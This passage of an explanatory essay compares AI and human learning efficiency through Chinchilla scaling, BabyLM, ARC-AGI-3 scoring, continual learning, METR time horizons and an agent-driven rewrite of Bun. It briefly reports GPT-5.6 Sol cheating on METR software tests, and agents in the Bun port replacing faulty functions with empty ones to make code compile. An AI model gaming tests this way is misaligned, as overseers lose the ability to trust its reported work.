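A well-known formula allows an estimate of what this would be worth. Researchers at DeepMind fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 language models, and it carries the name of Chinchilla, the model they then built:

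L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants.

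*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original constants did not fit the data well. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding in the published version made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974.

Suppose someone wants the same loss from as little text as possible and can afford any number of parameters.

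1. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given cost, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. A model that meets this condition is called compute-optimal, and its parameter term is β/α times its data term.
2. If the data term is x, the two terms together come to x(1 + β/α).
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow from x to x(1 + β/α) without raising the loss.
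4. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of text can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

All the estimates of this factor are far below 50,000. For an infinitely large model, it is about 8.5 with the published constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and about 7.1 with the corrected ones (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658). Patel's own figure is about ten. If the model is only 20 times larger, the corrected constants give a factor of about 4.

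The result depends on the starting point. Companies often train a fairly small model on much more text than would be compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Increasing the size of such a model saves more data than it would for a compute-optimal one. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula reduces the data needed by a factor of about 166, to 90 billion tokens. That would still be some 450 times Patel's figure for an adult.

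These calculations also apply the formula to models far larger than those used to fit it, which had at most about 16 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide a computing budget between parameters and text, but that advice doesn't cover infinitely large models. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of parameters and text depend on each other instead of adding up. On one large set of training runs, its error at model sizes outside the fitted range was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Such a formula might give a different saving.

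More importantly, the constants describe one kind of network trained by one method, predicting the next token of a text. They make it unlikely that a brain is simply a very large language model, but they don't limit what another method could achieve. EfficientZero V2 learned many Atari games from two hours of play because it planned with a model of the game, and its size mattered little. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for something as varied as language.

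Methods that reuse data can also make the gap look smaller than it is. A language model that reads the same text four times learns almost as much as it would from four times as much new text, so it seems four times as efficient if repeated readings aren't counted. Byrnes objects that a person's eighteen years already include the time she spends replaying experiences, such as going over a conversation in her head, when she takes in little that is new. He would therefore count a program's imagined practice as practice when comparing it with people.

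### Models trained on child-sized texts

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition held since 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child might encounter. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The best-known test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

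*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results. The best model was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives scores on the same test for Pythia, a family of ordinary language models trained on far more text.

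| Learner | Words of text | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | about 230 billion | 74% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | about 230 billion | 80.5% |
| Adult human raters | hundreds of millions | about 90% |

GPT-BERT scored higher than either Pythia model after training on less than a two-thousandth of the text. Better methods have thus greatly reduced the data needed to learn simple grammar, which counts against Patel's doubt that models have become more efficient learners. The comparison makes GPT-BERT look somewhat better than it is, because it went through its text many times, while a child hears each sentence once, and a third of that text came from a collection written by a larger language model.

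Grammar is also the easy part of learning a language. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. Yet GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words hardly did better than chance at forming questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" and leave "is" in place. Children learn this reliably, but in one of the reviewed studies, models trained on 50 million words did no better at it than models trained on 10 million.

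The most recent results show similar limits. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word class beat GPT-BERT on language tasks. By then the rules allowed only about ten passes through the text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded the public rankings of the 10-million-word class on 8 September 2026 in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Their own models, which an automated research system had developed, held the top two places with overall scores of 42.25 and 42.02, just ahead of the next model at 41.80. The ten models they compared got between 67 and 73 percent of the grammar pairs right. On everyday physical common sense they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. On tracking where things are after somebody moves them, they scored between 17 and 29 percent.

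The organisers also found no reliable in-context learning in models of this size. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times what Patel's adult has encountered. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 competition, still lists in-context learning as an open problem. Its absence is probably the most telling difference between these models and a child, who can follow the rules of a new game from a short explanation long before she has heard 100 million words.

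BabyLM also lets researchers test whether the kind of language children hear makes the difference. So far it hasn't for models. GPT-2 did equally well on the grammar pairs when trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children as on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences first, as parents roughly do, brought no consistent gain. In 2025 some entrants let a larger model correct or grade their model's writing, but none of these models beat those in the 100-million-word class that had learned from text alone. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children must learn by different computations. The results fit that conclusion, though having a larger model grade stories is a poor substitute for the attention of a parent who notices what a child is looking at.

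Rewriting the text has helped more. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score by 11 points, and their model ranked first in the new multilingual class when they submitted it. The large language model that prepared this small training text had itself been trained on much more text.

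### When the cost of data can be shared

Needing a lot of training data need not matter much commercially. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public program on the internet before she could write one would never be worth the cost of training, because she could then work on only one project at a time. A company can still profit from a model that learns this inefficiently, because it pays for the training once and uses the result in billions of sessions. If a skill costs $10 million to train, the training cost per use is one cent if people use it a billion times, but $10,000 if they use it only a thousand times.

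Common tasks therefore suit language models well. Many accountants and programmers do similar work, so there are many training examples and a large market for the finished skill. Patel notes that other jobs, including much of software engineering, involve problems every day that differ a good deal from anything in the training data.

Money can't always buy the missing text, either. BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate texts in more than 45 languages, has 100 million words for the best-supplied languages but only one million for the worst-supplied, though a child can grow up speaking any of them. Text is also scarce on a rare disease or a research technique that three laboratories have tried, where a newcomer has a few reports to read and perhaps a colleague to ask. A model can make up for the shortage by generating its own practice if there is a way to check its attempts, as AlphaZero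 did with the rules of chess. Otherwise, it has to learn from the same few examples as a person, and people still learn better from so few.

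## Unfamiliar puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 test

When people learn from only a few examples, they have to work out much of the task for themselves. Most AI tests can't separate the ability to do this from the results of long training, because developers know the tasks in advance and can train their models on them. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, use puzzles that neither the model nor its developers should have seen.

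### Why Chollet does not count skill from unlimited practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For a single task, his measure has roughly this form:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are anything the system has before it starts practising that helps with the task. Experience is the useful new information it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far a good solution has to differ from the simplest program that would have succeeded during practice. Suppose Ann and Ben reach the same skill at a task with difficulty 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If Ann needs 0.4 units of experience, her skill is multiplied by 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. If Ben needs 0.9 units, his is multiplied by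 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5, so he is half as intelligent as Ann on this task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that does a task, and no general method can find that length. He offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and accepted that other definitions could be valid. The formula also leaves out time and computing, so a machine that practises for an hour scores no higher than one that takes a year over the same experience.

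Experience lowers the result because enough of it can produce almost any skill. Chollet's example is a program that stores a good response to every situation it has encountered and looks up the nearest match for each new one. With unlimited examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning the next game. He also cited OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

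A person who plays chess well must have used her general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a program built or trained only for chess, so its skill is weaker evidence of general ability.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that a test built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The 2026 results give reason to take this concern seriously.

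### From coloured grids to games without instructions

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first test and five minutes in the second. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the first and 90.4 percent on the second.

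The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, believes that practice on similar puzzles explains part of such scores. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. Models receive ARC puzzles as tables of numbers. As evidence of such practice, the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a check in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers into the correct ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

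ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games. Twenty-five are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and another 55 are for a competition. The non-public games are harder and, by design, use different mechanics from the public ones.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or what the keys do. One public game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player must discover this by trying things. Later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects. Apart from the easy opening levels, they rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

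### How well people do

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. They had no training in the games and saw each one only once. A successful attempt typically took 8.1 minutes.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who usually tried each game finished it. According to the data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. These figures don't support the newsletter writer Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90 percent.

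### Scoring a level

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level it completes, the calculation is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 30 actions and the AI takes 40, the score is (30/40)², or 56 percent. With 60 actions it falls to 25 percent, so a system that tries everything gets little credit even if it eventually succeeds. To save money, the foundation stops a system after five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4 percent. A system that uses fewer actions than the human baseline can earn slightly more than 100 percent on a level, which can make up for a lower score on another level of the game.

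At the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best result among about ten players. ARC Prize soon changed it to the median player's result on each level, because one lucky early choice could make the second-best result almost impossible to match. If the second-best player had needed 24 actions in the example and the median player 30, the scores would have changed as follows.

| Actions by the AI | Score against the second-best player | Score against the median player |
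|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64% | 100% |
| 40 | 36% | 56% |
| 60 | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 6% | 9% |

ARC Prize put the average effect on overall scores at half a percentage point. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck do not lower the standard.

Later levels count for more. In ARC Prize's example of a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that completes only the first three can therefore score at most 6/15, or 40 percent. The final result is the average over all games, with a maximum of 100 percent.

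ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, so a system can consider thousands of possibilities before it presses a key without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, not how much computation. EfficientZero V2 also used more computation to reduce the experience it needed, learning Atari games from two hours of play.

### From half a percent to nearly all of it

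Scores rose from about 0.5 percent to almost 100 percent within six months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 100% |

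The March figure comes from the April revision of the technical paper. The best score in the first version was 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Faisal (2026) reported the December result in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses everything after each move except the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record grows too long.

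This setting also made a large difference for Astra's predecessor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of it. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided that the settings and the cost are reported with the results.

Outside reports emphasised the gap between Astra's two scores. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. But the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games, so Astra still had to work out their rules. In earlier tests, a specially designed harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 percent. On the game that only two of 14 people finished, the score stayed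 at 0.

The 99.9 percent score is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do when it remembers its own work. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models from different companies, which is the purpose of the Standard harness.

Astra's results at different settings support this. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7 percent, even when they allowed no extra reasoning. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used about half as many tokens, probably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

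With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

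### Cost and playing time

Astra was much more expensive than the human testers. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game, and its best Standard run cost $26,098, or $475 a game. ARC Prize calculates that it paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they finished 42 percent of their attempts, as they did with the public games, each finished game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's $342. The non-public games are harder, so the human cost per finished game is probably higher.

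These figures are prices, which may change quickly. Higher settings did not always cost more. Astra's best Standard run cost less than its runs at every lower setting and scored higher.

An AI agent can also need less experience than people, measured in actions, and still take more time on these puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that an agent called SARBLOH attempted the 25 public games and completed 143 of 183 levels in 8.2 hours. On a typical completed level, it needed 23 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. At 8.1 minutes a game, a person who succeeded every time would finish all 25 in about 3.4 hours.

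### General reasoning or training on similar games

Some of what Astra did looks like working out a problem. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test where it could run its own code, it wrote a route-finder for the maze game, then added combat rules and patrol movements. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result of that test as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

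But Astra may already have been trained on similar games. ARC-AGI-3's format had been public for months when the strongest models appeared, so a company could have trained its model on thousands of such games without seeing the test's private ones. The foundation warned of this at the launch, and it can't check what a company used for training.

The best evidence on this question concerns Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize attributed its July score on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar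 way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used, nor is it direct evidence about Astra.

The competition for open programs shows that a high score doesn't require one of the largest models. The company Tufa Labs won the competition's first milestone prize in June with a program that treats each game as a coding problem and ran on an open model of 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that tools the team designed by hand made the model play worse. In December, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. That is higher than Astra's Standard score, though the competition uses different secret games and its entrants prepare specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

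People also disagree about which ability limits the scores. The foundation concluded from the Duke results that models are not limited by their ability to read the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If the paper is right, part of the rise since March may come from models learning to recognize objects in a table of numbers, which is a narrower gain than learning to reason about anything new.

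The high scores can't settle the question because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken within a game, while Chollet's formula divides skill by priors and experience together. Anything Astra learned about games in training is part of its priors, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that was relevant. The testers also had priors from years of handling objects and perhaps from playing video games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a fair comparison needs similar priors on both sides, and ARC-AGI-3 can only approximate that by leaving out language and cultural symbols.

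The results show that a trained model can learn the rules of a new game of this kind in fewer moves than most people who complete it, without any change to its weights. This finding weakens the claim that machines are good only at what they have practised, though people may still be better at acquiring a lasting skill from little experience. A stronger test would use a new kind of puzzle invented after the model's training ended.

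### What closed games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as a way to observe whether a system revises its ideas as evidence comes in, rather than as a definition of reasoning. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that the results do not show whether Astra can do most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

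Fixed rules make learning much easier. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often learn a rule from one well-chosen move. A biologist who repeats an experiment may get a different result, so it can take many repetitions to learn whether a drug had any effect.

The designers also made sure that every game has a solution and that people can find it in about 20 minutes. Someone working on an open problem, by contrast, may not know whether a solution exists or whether she has asked the right question. She also has to keep track of the problem for months or years, while a typical winning game of ARC-AGI-3 lasts about eight minutes.

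## Whether machines tire or forget on long tasks

Computers seem well suited to problems that take months or years, because they can run day and night, apart from crashes and repairs, and can keep an exact record of their work. A company can also copy a model's weights exactly, so copies of a single trained model can handle millions of conversations at the same time.

### How copies pool what they learn

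Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that copying gives machines a further advantage. He compares a set of identical models to 10,000 people who all instantly know whatever any of them learns. People share knowledge mainly by talking, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Copies of a model can exchange changes to billions of weights.

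Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each read a different million words. Each copy computes how its weights should change to predict its own text better. The machines then average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each has learned from a billion words. In practice, they average after every small batch of text, because the weights of copies that learn separately for long diverge, which makes averaging work less well.

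Copies pool what they learn only during training, so copies working for different customers do not learn from each other. Pooling also gives every copy the same weaknesses. For example, all copies of a version of KataGo misjudge the same encircled groups of stones, so anyone who has learned to exploit this can beat them all.

### New training can damage old skills

A neural network stores its skills in shared weights, so learning something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add one to a number and then lost this ability while learning to add two.

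Large language models can also forget what they know when they learn something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts from a trivia collection and then tested it on other factual questions. When training could change all of the model's weights, its score on those questions fell by 89 percent. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71 percent. With the researchers' own method, it fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. Their model had a large store of memory slots, and training changed only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Most models have no such store, and remembering trivia is a simpler test than keeping a skill.

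Companies can limit forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, but each update then takes more computing, and the company has to know which old skills to protect.

### Most models learn nothing lasting from their work

Since in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, whatever a deployed model works out during a task disappears unless software keeps a record of it. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, rose sharply when its software preserved its reasoning.

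Transferring the content of a text into a model's weights is difficult. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could answer questions about a short passage without having it in context.

| What the model had trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the passage | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and conclusions the model drew from it | 39.7% |
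| The same, after practice at writing useful conclusions | 47.0% |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing. It retained much of the content only after restating it in other forms, and when the researchers trained it on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones, therefore remained a research problem in 2025 and 2026, despite some progress. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that models forget less when they learn by reinforcement than when they imitate given answers, because reinforcement changes their earlier behaviour less. Published demonstrations mostly involve a few tasks or some thousands of facts, far less than months of varied work would. In everyday use, agents mainly rely on written notes that they or their successors read later.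 Notes are good for recording facts and decisions, but they are probably less useful for skills that a person acquires over hundreds of attempts and could not fully describe.

### Long texts make details harder to find

Models can now accept a million tokens or more of text, but they may use it badly at much shorter lengths. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests models by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text and asking a question that shares no important words with it. The sentence might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, fell from 99.3 percent on short texts to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. Most of the others fell below half of their short-text scores.

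Newer models do better with long inputs. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on a test of finding particular passages in a million tokens, compared with 18.5 percent for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the company's own figures, and finding a passage is easier than reasoning about how hundreds of passages fit together.

This loss is the most like fatigue of the three, since performance can get worse as a session goes on. Unlike a tired person, who needs a night's sleep, a model can start again at once with a short summary, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out.

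### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of performance on longer tasks. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an estimated even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if no reliable times exist.
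2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is found the same way.

A task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and whoever is doing it has to know what has already failed.

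*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent horizon and reported that leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The constant-failure-rate model

An agent that can do an eight-hour task might seem able to do a sixteen-hour one by working twice as long. The philosopher Toby Ord explained why this doesn't follow. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success would then decline like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

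S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The predicted 80 percent horizon is 0.322 × T₅₀, or about a third of the 50 percent horizon, because three pieces of work that each have an 80 percent chance of success have about a 51 percent chance of all succeeding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80 percent horizon was 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is close for such noisy data.

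The constant-failure-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's original set of tasks gave it a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. At a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 should have completed 94 percent of 27-minute tasks, rather than the estimated 80 percent.

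### What the pattern of failures suggests

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate as his best guess. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it would in a worker who tires. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model he examined, mostly around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. The formula then gives these chances of success.

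| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, still longer than the measured 27 minutes. Matching that figure would require a k of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models, which Ord says puzzles him. The test data were limited, so chance may account for some of the difference.

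OpenAI's records of its own research work are consistent with this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. If the failure rate per hour were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and the agents would complete only 21 percent of the longer tasks.

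The failure rate can fall even if agents don't improve as they go along. If some tasks are easy for a model and others are nearly impossible, averaging over all of them produces the same curve. METR's results for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3 percent of the tasks. GPT-5's success seems to have depended mostly on what a task required, and much less on accidents that accumulated over time.

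METR's data contain no clear sign of fatigue. They don't rule it out either, because longer tasks also tend to be harder and to fill more of the context window. A more direct test would be to give an agent the same short task at the start and end of a long session.

People's success rates still fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Ord suggested in 2025 that people may be better at noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes. He added that the human curve could also be flatter because it combines strong and weak participants.

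It is even harder to estimate how long an agent can work almost without fail. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but according to Ord it gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer.

### The latest horizons

Longer horizons have made the measurements less certain. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks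 were left that could show its limit.

In May, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR trusted none of these values.

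METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that with longer tasks in the set, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal relies partly on reporting by The Information. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

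Horizons are also shorter on real work than on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data on internal work to estimate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times paid professionals who are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of their time. Real assignments are also less clearly defined, and a program can't always score them.

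### An 11-day software port

Agents can nevertheless complete a very large job if people or other programs catch their mistakes. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Sumner wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days and added about a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used.

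Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and saved them in a guide. Agents then listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would not simply accept that reasoning.

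Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. In the first minutes, agents interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that caused it. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

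The other safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Rust version. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers this crucial to the project. Two days after the first full automated test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the agents had not skipped any.

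Checks like these keep small failure rates from adding up. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If a checker catches every failure and a second attempt also succeeds 99 percent of the time, the figure rises to 99 percent. Such checking was possible because Bun's old version already defined what the new one should do. People working on an open problem usually have no finished version to compare with.

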